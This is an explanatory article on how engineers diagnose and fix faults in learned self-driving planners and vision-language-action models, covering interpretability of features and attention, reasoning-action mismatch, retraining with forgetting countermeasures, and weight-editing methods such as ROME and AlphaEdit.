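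Suppose a network brakes in response to two cues, the brake lights of the car ahead and a shrinking gap. The cues nearly always appear together in the recordings, so training gives each a weight of 0.5. Developers then remove the brake-light cue because it sometimes misfires, and retrain the network. The weight on the gap rises to 1 to compensate, so the car now reacts twice as strongly to a shrinking gap when no brake lights are on.

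Separate modules can also come to depend on each other's errors. If a perception module reports cyclists as half a metre farther away than they are, a planner trained on its output may learn to leave an extra half-metre. Correcting the perception module then makes the car keep too far from cyclists. Waymo's school bus fault also came from a change to one module, prediction.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for entanglement inside GTRS, a planner that scores candidate paths with separate outputs for progress, collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and other criteria. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and picked out features that were active when a car was ahead. Those features affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers suggest that the planner had learned a correlation, since a car stopping ahead often means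 there is a light or junction. An engineer who weakened these features to fix unnecessary braking could therefore also change how the planner behaves at lights.

They also switched off three features by setting them to zero. They chose these for their influence on the outputs, including one that had been lowering several scores. The planner's overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. Its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538 because it now chose more cautious paths. The experiment shows that researchers can find influential features and improve a planner without retraining it. But none of the three features had a single effect on driving that an engineer could name, and adding the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496.

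Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features affected driving in the way their apparent meanings suggested. They found features that responded when they added a red light, stop sign or pedestrian to an image, then increased each feature directly and measured the change in braking. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was only 0.172. So an engineer who finds a "stop sign" feature this way cannot assume that it controls stopping at stop signs.

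### Explanations that don't match the computation

Many planners use an attention mechanism, which calculates how strongly to mix information from each input into each output. Developers often display the attention weights as a map of what the car was responding to. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked this on more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects. They removed each object in turn and measured how much the plan changed:

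*R* = max(Δ*v* / 2.0 m/s, Δ*p* / 1.5 m)

Here Δ*v* is the change in planned speed and Δ*p* is the average shift in the planned path. An object is relevant if *R* is greater than 1. If removing a cyclist raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 m, *R* is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the cyclist is relevant.

The researchers tried three ways of combining attention weights, and none reliably identified the relevant objects. A low threshold flagged many irrelevant objects, while a high one missed relevant ones. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but less well at junctions and on multi-lane roads, where mistakes are likely to be harder to explain. To set the thresholds in the formula, the researchers shuffled the order of the objects in the list, which should not affect the driving, but in about one case in a hundred it changed the planned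 speed by more than 2 m/s.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) offer a more readable explanation. They process camera images with a language model and may write text such as "slow down for the cyclist" before they produce a path, but the text need not determine the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of these models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, so a model could write that the car is yielding and still produce a path that doesn't yield.

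In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four VLAs and had each model produce a new path. Some edits reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the effect of these edits and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

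In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, the most effective change to the text's meaning moved the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an average effect about 16% as large as blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had an effect about 3% as large.

The researchers also compared each model's unedited text with its own path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. The test may count some of Alpamayo's correct moves as mismatches on bends, since a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Even so, Alpamayo's typical endpoint differed by only a centimetre between scenes with "left" in the text and those with "right".

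These results show that an explanation can accurately describe a car's driving without causing it. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing what the text said had little effect on the path. An engineer could use the text to see what the car was about to do, but correcting the reasoning in it would not necessarily correct the driving.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Some of the low scores may reflect poor formatting, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. Accuracy had almost no correlation with path error (−0.1), but 13 models are too few to establish whether the two are related. When the researchers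 gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning in one scene, its path stayed the same. However, a larger test by Manalu and colleagues suggests that the reasoning text does have some influence on this model.

Developers are trying to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several models whose training rewards agreement between the two. Other developers check for agreement while the car drives. This is difficult because, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains, the reasoning text usually refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "yield to the cyclist", a monitor has to locate the cyclist and determine which paths would count as yielding.

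### Four kinds of fault

Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues that engineers need to know what kind of mistake a system made before they can correct it. Lou distinguishes four kinds in *Why world models must do more than simulate*. The table applies them to the stop-sign car.

| Fault | What happened at the stop sign | What engineers would work on |
|---|---|---|
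| Wrong perception | The car failed to detect the cyclist | Perception |
| Wrong intent | It detected the cyclist but decided to go first | The policy |
| Poor execution | It decided to wait but rolled past the line | Vehicle control |
| Wrong model of other road users | It expected the cyclist to slow down | The simulated world used for training |

The fourth fault is easy to miss. If simulated cyclists always brake for the car, a policy can learn that pulling out is safe. Adding recordings of real cyclists to its perception training wouldn't help, because the car already detects cyclists. Lou wants training systems to identify automatically whether the weakness lies in the policy, its execution or the training world. Without these distinctions, he warns, a team can keep adding data while learning little about what needs fixing.

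Lou presents no experiment showing that engineers can sort real failures this way, but a simpler version of this sorting exists. *AgentMoT* (2026) describes a driving system with three alternative ways of producing an action and a language-model agent that helps manage them. Its developers used recorded decisions and controls to separate errors in the action itself, the choice between alternatives, the agent's decision and the execution of a skill. They recorded events caused by the scenario separately. At least one alternative failed on 61 of 139 training routes, and all three failed on 32 of those. On the other 29, choosing a different alternative might have avoided the failure. The developers could tell these cases apart because their system records each choice separately, which a single network that turns images into a path may not do.

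Automated diagnosis can also be much cruder. *CorrectAD* (2025) shows a model video of a planner's collision and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused it. The answer can guide the search for new training data, but it may be plausible without being the real cause, because the model views the collision from outside the planner.

### Diagnosis without a full account of the weights

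Developers of end-to-end systems reply that they can find faults without understanding every weight. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued this at a computer vision conference in October 2025. According to King of Computer Media's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), Tesla's network can produce intermediate outputs for debugging, including written reasoning and a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings that takes about 220 milliseconds. Tesla also has a learned simulator that can replay real drives, change them and let the policy respond.

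Intermediate outputs can rule out some explanations. If the cyclist is missing from the 3D reconstruction, perception is the obvious place to look. If the cyclist is there, the network had the information, but the planner may not have used it. The results on attention and written reasoning are a good reason to test whether it did.

Counterfactual simulation provides such a test, and the evidence for it is stronger. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could measure every object's influence because their simulator let them remove one and keep everything else the same. Older diagnostic tools use a similar idea. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes one, ROCAS, which narrows down the cause of a failure by rerunning a scenario with different software settings and physical conditions.

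Removing objects one at a time can fail to show why a car stopped. If a cyclist and a pedestrian are both crossing, the car still waits for one when the other is removed, so both appear irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. But that would miss an object that matters only in combination with another, such as a parked van that hides the cyclist.

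Camera-based systems also require more work than planners that receive a list of objects. Manalu and colleagues had to erase objects, along with their shadows and reflections, from every relevant frame and camera view. People rated the edited images 4.61 out of 5 on average, but the researchers still had to check them by hand and discard scenes where traces remained. This produced 157 usable objects for Alpamayo-1.5, while Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could process tens of thousands of scenes automatically.

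With these tools, engineers could replay the stop-sign car's approach with and without the cyclist. If the plan stayed the same, this would show that the cyclist had no influence on it, and engineers could check the intermediate outputs for signs that the car had detected the bicycle. They could then vary the car's speed or the cyclist's position to find out what did change the plan. This would narrow the fault down to a stage and perhaps a cue, which is often enough to decide what data to collect. It wouldn't identify the training examples from which the network learned to pull out, or guarantee that it would learn to wait from new ones. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the usual process as repeated rounds of data selection and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses". Better diagnosis can improve these guesses, but developers still have to retrain the network to test them.

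## How does retraining correct one behaviour, and what else does it change?

Companies usually correct a learned driving system by retraining it on examples of the situation it got wrong. *CorrectAD*, written partly at the carmaker Li Auto, describes the typical process. The team that operates the cars reports a failure, a product manager decides what data would help, and a data team collects and annotates similar scenes. This often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario.

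For the car that pulls out in front of cyclists, a full cycle might look like this:

1. A safety driver brakes for a cyclist, and engineers save the recording.
2. They search the fleet's recordings for other cyclists crossing at stop signs. If they find too few, they generate more.
3. They label each case with what the car should have done, such as waiting until the bicycle has passed.
4. They mix the new cases with data from earlier training.
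5. They fine-tune the existing network on the mixture.
6. They run the old and new versions on the same test cases and compare the results.
7. If the new version is good enough, they release it, perhaps to a small group of cars first.

Sometimes engineers can correct a behaviour just by changing which recordings the network learns from. comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, was poor at detecting stopped cars ahead, especially when approaching them slowly. A filter had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames from the training data for that task. According to the company's release note *openpilot 0.10*, developers reduced this share to 52%. They then checked the retrained network on real drives and on 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car.

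Labelling is hard because a recording of a failure shows only what the car should not have done. Engineers can ask an expert driver to label every situation the policy encounters, but Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Mistakes* that this is often too expensive at the scale of real driving. Their method looks for moments connected with a failure when the car could still have avoided it, then searches a fixed library of paths for one that would have worked. It skips moments when no path would have worked, because a label there could only mislead the network. For the stop-sign car, the useful moment is before it pulls out, because a tenth of a second before it hits the bicycle is too late.

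### Why a narrow correction spreads

Each training case has a loss, a number that grows as the network's action gets further from the labelled one. The gradient of a case lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. To reduce the loss, the training program moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the failed case has gradient *g*<sub>f</sub> and the step size is η, the weights change by −η*g*<sub>f</sub>.

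That step also changes the loss of every other case that depends on those weights. For an old case with gradient *g*<sub>o</sub>, the change is approximately

Δ*L*<sub>o</sub> ≈ −η (*g*<sub>f</sub> · *g*<sub>o</sub>)

The dot product *g*<sub>f</sub> · *g*<sub>o</sub> multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The correction also improves the old case if this sum is positive, and makes it worse if the sum is negative.

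Suppose a network has two weights. In the failed case, a cyclist is crossing and the car should wait. In the old case, a cyclist is standing on the pavement and the car correctly pulls out. The gradients are (1, −1) for the failed case and (−0.5, 0.2) for the old one, and the step size is 0.1.

- The failed case's loss changes by −0.1 × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = −0.2.
- The old case's loss changes by −0.1 × (1 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.2) = +0.07.

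The step lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Both changes make the car more likely to wait for the crossing cyclist, but they also make it less likely to pull out past the stationary one.

One small step will rarely turn a pass into a fail. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so engineers can't work out the total damage from the first step. They can also calculate the dot product only for old cases they have stored.

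Accumulated damage leads to catastrophic forgetting. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that learned by trial and error in a simulator and succeeded in 55.09% of its closed-loop tests after two rounds of training. Further rounds cut that to 45.12%. Its developers attribute the drop to forgetting, so they stop after two rounds. A network can also forget things that no driving test measures directly. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a vision-language model on driving data erodes the broad knowledge that made the model attractive for driving.

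### Replay, penalties and small added modules

The simplest countermeasure is replay, which mixes stored old cases into the new training data. Gradient projection is stricter and removes the part of each step that would affect the old cases. The table shows the results of both methods on the two-weight example. In the replay row, the old case and the failed case count equally.

| Method | Direction the step moves against | Change in failed case's loss | Change in old case's loss |
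|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (1, −1) | −0.200 | +0.070 |
| Replay | (0.5, −0.8) | −0.130 | +0.041 |
| Gradient projection | (−0.21, −0.52) | −0.031 | 0 |

Both methods protect the old case by making the correction slower. Projection keeps less than a sixth of the original improvement in this example because the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A real network has far more weights, so more steps can help one case without affecting another, but each old case that engineers protect rules out some of those steps. Replay also needs storage and extra computation, and it does not directly protect cases unlike those in the store.

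Engineers can instead penalise the new network for moving away from the old one. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + (λ/2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub> (*w*<sub>i</sub> − *w*<sub>i,old</sub>)²

Here *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero at the start, so it doesn't affect the first step, but it grows as important weights move. The network loses the old behaviour if λ is too small and cannot learn the correction if λ is too large.

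Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared ways of improving a camera-based planner on NAVSIM. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limited forgetting in general but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method they tried. It also needed much more computation than adding small modules.

Another kind of penalty keeps part of the original training objective. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned their planner with reinforcement learning alone. It had fewer collisions than the original, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 80.9, and its overall score rose only from 87.0 to 87.9. When they also kept rewarding it for imitating human drivers, its progress score reached 84.3 and its overall score 89.7. The imitation objective seems to have kept the planner from reducing collisions simply by driving too cautiously.

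Small added modules leave the original weights alone. A low-rank adapter adds a correction to a layer's weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + (1/*r*) *AB*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank *r* of 8, *A* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *B* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together they contain 16,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so engineers can restore the old network exactly by removing them. But while the adapter is active, *AB* affects how the layer processes every scene, so even a small adapter can change driving in many situations.

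### How much old behaviour survives

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested these countermeasures on two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They treated an existing version of each planner as the one in service, then trained it on seven groups of recorded nuPlan scenes, one group after another. The groups had labels such as following a vehicle, waiting for pedestrians and standing still. The researchers then ran the old and updated planners through the same 56 closed-loop scenarios. The original PlanTF passed 32 of them and the original Diffusion Planner passed 48.

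| Planner | Training method | Share of weights trained | Old passes lost | New passes gained | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 19 | 4 | 41% |
| PlanTF | Adapters | 1.62% | 12 | 4 | 63% |
| PlanTF | Adapters with replay | 1.62% | 9 | 5 | 72% |
| PlanTF | Adapters with projection | 1.62% | 9 | 3 | 72% |
| Diffusion Planner | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 14 | 3 | 71% |
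| Diffusion Planner | Adapters | 0.61% | 28 | 2 | 42% |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters with replay | 0.61% | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters with projection | 0.61% | 1 | 3 | 98% |

Adapters alone protected PlanTF better than full fine-tuning did, but they made Diffusion Planner lose twice as many old passes as full fine-tuning did. The adapters in the table are small extra layers, which lowered Diffusion Planner's average closed-loop score from 0.82 to 0.32. Low-rank adapters lowered it to 0.53. Training less than 1% of a network's weights therefore does not guarantee that most of its behaviour will stay the same.

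Most of Diffusion Planner's performance loss came from a single update, on the "stationary" group. When the researchers moved that group earlier in the sequence, its update caused the same damage, and the next update largely reversed it. Replay prevented nearly all of the damage when the group came last, but required processing 19% more training samples. It couldn't help when the group came first, because the researchers had stored no earlier cases to replay. They also didn't average the model's weights over the course of training, and omitting this common technique may have made the damage worse.

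Despite the 98% retention rates, all eight updated planners, including the two Diffusion Planner versions with replay and projection, had a lower average score than the originals on a larger set of 630 scenarios. Li and colleagues then trained each planner on all seven groups at once to rule out forgetting between successive updates. This recovered much of the loss, but the closed-loop scores still did not exceed those of the original planners.

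These updates used ordinary human driving, not examples chosen to correct a known fault, so the experiment is better evidence of what retraining breaks than of how well a targeted correction works. It also shows that an update can change many individual results with little effect on the pass rate. On average, a PlanTF update changed the pass or fail result in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on, while the pass rate in those scenarios fell by no more than 6 percentage points. Some of these changes were due to chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

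### Generating the missing cases

*CorrectAD* automates most of the correction cycle. After diagnosing a collision, its language-model agent writes a description of the training data needed. It then searches the existing training set for scenes that match the description and extracts their layouts, including the road and the positions of other vehicles. A video generator uses each layout to produce new footage for six cameras, and the layout also provides the annotations for that footage. The system then fine-tunes the planner on the old and new data together and looks for remaining failures.

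The main test was open-loop and used nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. After three rounds, the UniAD planner's collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%, and its average path error fell from 1.03 m to 0.98 m. A second planner, VAD, improved less, with its collision rate falling from 0.22% to 0.20%. The improvement depended on the new data. Adding random copies of old training scenes raised UniAD's collision rate to 0.35%, and using generated video without the diagnosis left it at 0.31%.

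*CorrectAD* did measure regressions, though only in a small case study of UniAD. These are its counts of failures in the validation set:

| Round | Failures before | Fixed | New failures | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 14 |

The three rounds of retraining fixed 16 failures and introduced 8 new ones. The first round introduced one failure for every four fixes, and the last introduced four for every six. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, and some of the new failures may have been old ones that returned after an earlier fix. Still, the results suggest that repeated rounds of correction could bring less and less progress.

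Two of the paper's headline figures appear to be wrong. Its abstract gives 62.5% as the share of nuScenes failures corrected, but 10 out of 16 failures, or 62.5%, remained in the last round. The abstract also reports 27% fewer collisions on a much larger private data set. The results for that data set include no collision rate, but the average path error fell by 27%, from 0.85 m to 0.62 m.

The open-loop gains are weak evidence that the planners would drive better. Li and colleagues found that open-loop error fell in 6 of 12 updated versions of PlanTF, but all 12 scored worse in closed loop. On NAVSIM, which also scores safety and progress, *CorrectAD* raised a third planner's score from 83.8 to 84.7. *CorrectAD* counts only collisions as failures, so it would not try to correct a car that crosses a solid line. It is also limited by the quality of its generated video, since *Seeing Clearly,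 Forgetting Deeply* (2025) found that fine-tuning a generator on driving scenes can sharpen its images but make pedestrians move less realistically.

### Learning from failed paths

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) correct a vision-language-action model without generating new video. They have the model plan paths for its training scenes, then run each path in a simulator to find those that cause a collision or leave the road. The simulator also identifies what went wrong, such as which object the car hit and when, so they don't have to rely on a language model's guess about the cause.

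For each failed path, the researchers search a bank of human paths for a similar one that is safe in the same scene. If the car drifts off the outside of a bend, for example, the correction might be a slightly tighter turn at the same speed. During training, the model receives the scene and its failed path and learns to produce the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. On the road, it would plan directly from the scene, without first diagnosing and correcting a failed path.

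The model then goes through a round of reinforcement learning, in which a path that meets the safety conditions gets a reward between 2 and 2.75 and any other path gets between 0 and 1. Progress counts only for safe paths, so the model cannot make up for a collision by getting further along the road.

The correction step alone raised the model's NAVSIM score from 87.7 to 88.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.7. Using the human driver's path as the correction, instead of a retrieved one, gave a smaller first gain, to 88.2, even though the human paths scored slightly higher on average. Smaller changes to the model's behaviour may therefore be easier to learn, as we would expect from the gradient calculation.

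Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score to 91.2 even without the correction step. Adding the correction step raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.8 to 98.7 but lowered the score for progress toward the destination from 88.8 to 87.2.

Sun and colleagues report only averages, so their results do not show how many scenes the new version fails that the old one passed. The share of scenes in which the car stayed on the road rose from 95.8% to 98.2%, or about 290 fewer failures across NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes. The training could have fixed 290 failures and caused none, or fixed 390 and caused 100. Comparing the two versions scene by scene would show how many it caused.

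### Retraining inside a learned simulator

comma.ai corrects its policy partly by changing the simulator in which it trains. The company's earlier simulator took recorded images and redrew them from the position the car would have reached. This worked only within about 4 metres of the recorded path and left visible flaws in the images. Goff and colleagues found that the flaws varied with the car's distance from the recorded path. The policy learned to use them as a cue for its next action, although they do not exist on a real road.

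The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movements. comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It is also the second network whose actions the policy learns to match. It receives images from slightly later in the recording, which show where the human driver ended up. During training, comma.ai adds errors to the policy's steering, acceleration and timing, and keeps generating new drives with the latest version of the policy.

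Changing the simulator corrected a fault in openpilot, a product already in use. Earlier versions did not reliably reach a reasonable speed on motorways when the learned policy controlled the accelerator and brakes. In its release note *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai traces this to the old simulator, which could reproduce only small changes in speed, so the policy had seen few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a suitable speed. More motorway recordings might not have helped, since the simulator could not have turned them into the missing examples. This is a version of the fourth fault on Lou's list, a problem in the simulated world used for training.

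Developers tested the new policy by starting it at different speeds on an empty simulated motorway and letting it settle. The release note describes the policy as much more confident in choosing a suitable speed. comma.ai also put it into a test version of openpilot, and users of that version began choosing the learned speed control over conventional cruise control. This suggests that the correction worked in ordinary driving, but people who install test versions may tolerate faults that other drivers would not. The company also retrained the policy's steering in the new simulator, but published no count of situations that the previous version had handled better.

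## Can a network's weights be edited directly?

Unlike fine-tuning, model editing calculates a change to a few chosen weights, often in a single step. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models, usually to change one fact at a time. For example, an edit can change a model's completion of "The Space Needle is located in the city of" from "Seattle" to "Paris". Researchers often use false facts like this one because a model is unlikely to produce them without the edit.

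### Changing what a layer returns

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats the weight matrix *W* of one layer as a lookup table. The layer receives a vector *k*, the key, and returns *Wk*, the value. In the example, the key represents the Space Needle and the value carries what the network has stored about it. The edit should make the layer return a new value *v*∗ for this key while changing *W* as little as possible.

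Any change *D* that achieves this must satisfy *Dk* = *v*∗ − *Wk*. The parts of *D*'s rows that are perpendicular to *k* contribute nothing to *Dk*, so in the smallest possible change they are zero. This gives

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* cancels the fraction and leaves *v*∗, as required. The change has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of the same vector. For any other key *q*, the layer's output shifts by

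(*v*∗ − *Wk*)(*k*ᵀ*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The edit therefore has no effect on keys perpendicular to *k*, but it affects every other key in proportion to its overlap with *k*.

Suppose *W* is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and the edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The formula gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the output for the related key (0.6, 0.8) changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

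ROME reduces this side effect for keys that occur often. It replaces *k*ᵀ in the formula with (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *C* summarises the keys that the layer receives while processing a sample of Wikipedia text. If *C* is the identity matrix, the result is the simple edit. A later method, AlphaEdit, projects the change so that it has no effect on a set of protected keys.

The table compares the three edits. For ROME, the assumed sample contains only the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the first occurs nine times as often as the second. For AlphaEdit, the protected key is (0.6, 0.8).

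| Key | Value before | Simple edit | ROME's weighting | AlphaEdit's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.63, 0.37) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Both refinements protect the common key but change the output for (0, 1), which the simple edit left alone. Protecting (0, 1) as well would make the edit impossible, because with only two dimensions there would be no direction left for the change. The layers of a language model have thousands of dimensions, so an edit has many more directions available, but it can still change the outputs for keys that were not in the sample.

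### Choosing the key, the value and the layer

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. To find the key for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues record the layer's activations at the last token of the name and average them over 50 random introductory texts. They find the new value by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model predicts "Paris" while penalising changes to how it completes "Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search, and the researchers then use the formula to insert the result into them.

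Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing. They first ran the model normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that it was likely to fail to recall the fact. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its original value. If this brought back the right answer, the activation mattered for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Edits also worked best on average in the middle layers.

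In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing gave no useful indication of which layer to edit to change a particular fact. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The best place to override a piece of information may therefore not be where the activations carry it, so locating the network's representation of a cyclist would not necessarily show engineers which weights to change.

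### Other ways to edit a model

MEMIT extends ROME to edit thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of the errors on new and old keys. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all belong to the locate-and-edit family.

MEND trains a second network to edit the first. The second network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for a single example and converts it into a weight change intended to alter the answer to that example without making other answers worse. The quality of its edits depends on the edits it was trained on.

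Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections in an external memory. SERAC uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, a smaller model answers using that correction; otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE stores keys and replacement values beside one layer. When the layer's activation is close enough to a stored key, GRACE substitutes the corresponding value. Both methods, like the gate in Guan and Li's driving correction, depend on recognising the right cases.

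ReasonEdit (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also uses a memory, to correct models that answer questions about images. Users explain why an answer is wrong, and the system stores the explanation and retrieves it for relevant questions. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier editing methods did not address image questions that require much reasoning.

The rank-one edit came from work on image generators. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted it to image classifiers in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. One problem they studied, which was close to driving, was a classifier that made mistakes when vehicles were on snow instead of road. They used a single example image to edit a layer so that it treated snow like asphalt. They aimed to correct a rule that the classifier applied to many kinds of vehicle, without collecting snowy pictures of each one.

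### Success, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. Success, which some papers call efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits that produce the new answer to the original question. Generalisation is the share that also produce it when the question is rephrased. Locality measures how well the model keeps its answers to questions the edit should not affect. Locality resembles the retention rate for driving tests, except that some researchers also count answers that were wrong before the edit.

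The choice of unrelated questions greatly affects how much damage a test detects. Meng and colleagues found that an edit rarely disturbs randomly chosen facts, because most have little to do with it. They therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, which includes questions about closely related subjects. For example, after changing Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, they asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. MEND changed Millikan's field to medicine too, while ROME did not.

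These are the CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME scores well on all three measures, but the test is lenient. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes a sentence about Seattle's best-known landmark.

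### Weaker results in realistic tests

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct language models' wrong answers to questions. Editing succeeded about 96% of the time in conventional tests. When the edited model had to write its own answer, six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2, one of the models tested. ROME succeeded in 58.5% of cases, MEMIT in 55.2%, MEND in 33.3% and GRACE in 1.2%.

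Much of the gap came from a procedure called teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether it predicts the next token, then repeats this with a longer correct beginning. An early mistake therefore cannot lead to later ones. Open-loop evaluation of a driving policy has the same weakness.

The conventional tests also cut the answer off at the correct length. In one comparison on another model, Llama-3, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to end the answer itself. It often wrote the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Adding ordinary task instructions before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, which suggests that the stored key no longer matched.

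An edit can also attach an answer to a subject without capturing the meaning of the statement. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a model edited with a statement of the form "X is not Y". The model then tended to answer "Y" when asked what X is, and gave the same answer when asked what X is not. The paper suggests that editing may rely on shortcuts to the target words. A car could show the same fault if an edit made it brake whenever a bicycle was visible, regardless of what the cyclist was doing.

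### Damage from successive edits

Developers would need to correct a product repeatedly, and each edit can damage earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three language models. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND then answered no more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Those edited with GRACE kept all their answers to unrelated questions but got only about 2% of the edited ones right. A form of fine-tuning did best on the edited questions, averaging 40.5%, but no model edited this way kept more than about 20% of its answers to unrelated questions.

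In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to how far the weights can drift. The upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in MEMIT, but only logarithmically in AlphaEdit, which takes account of earlier keys. In their tests on Llama-3, both methods still failed after 2,000 edits, and the model's general language ability also fell.

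Their solution keeps a running summary of all earlier keys and calculates each update so that the result is the same as making all the edits together. The limit on the size of the weights stays constant regardless of the number of edits. The exact equivalence holds for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets, though rounding errors can still build up.

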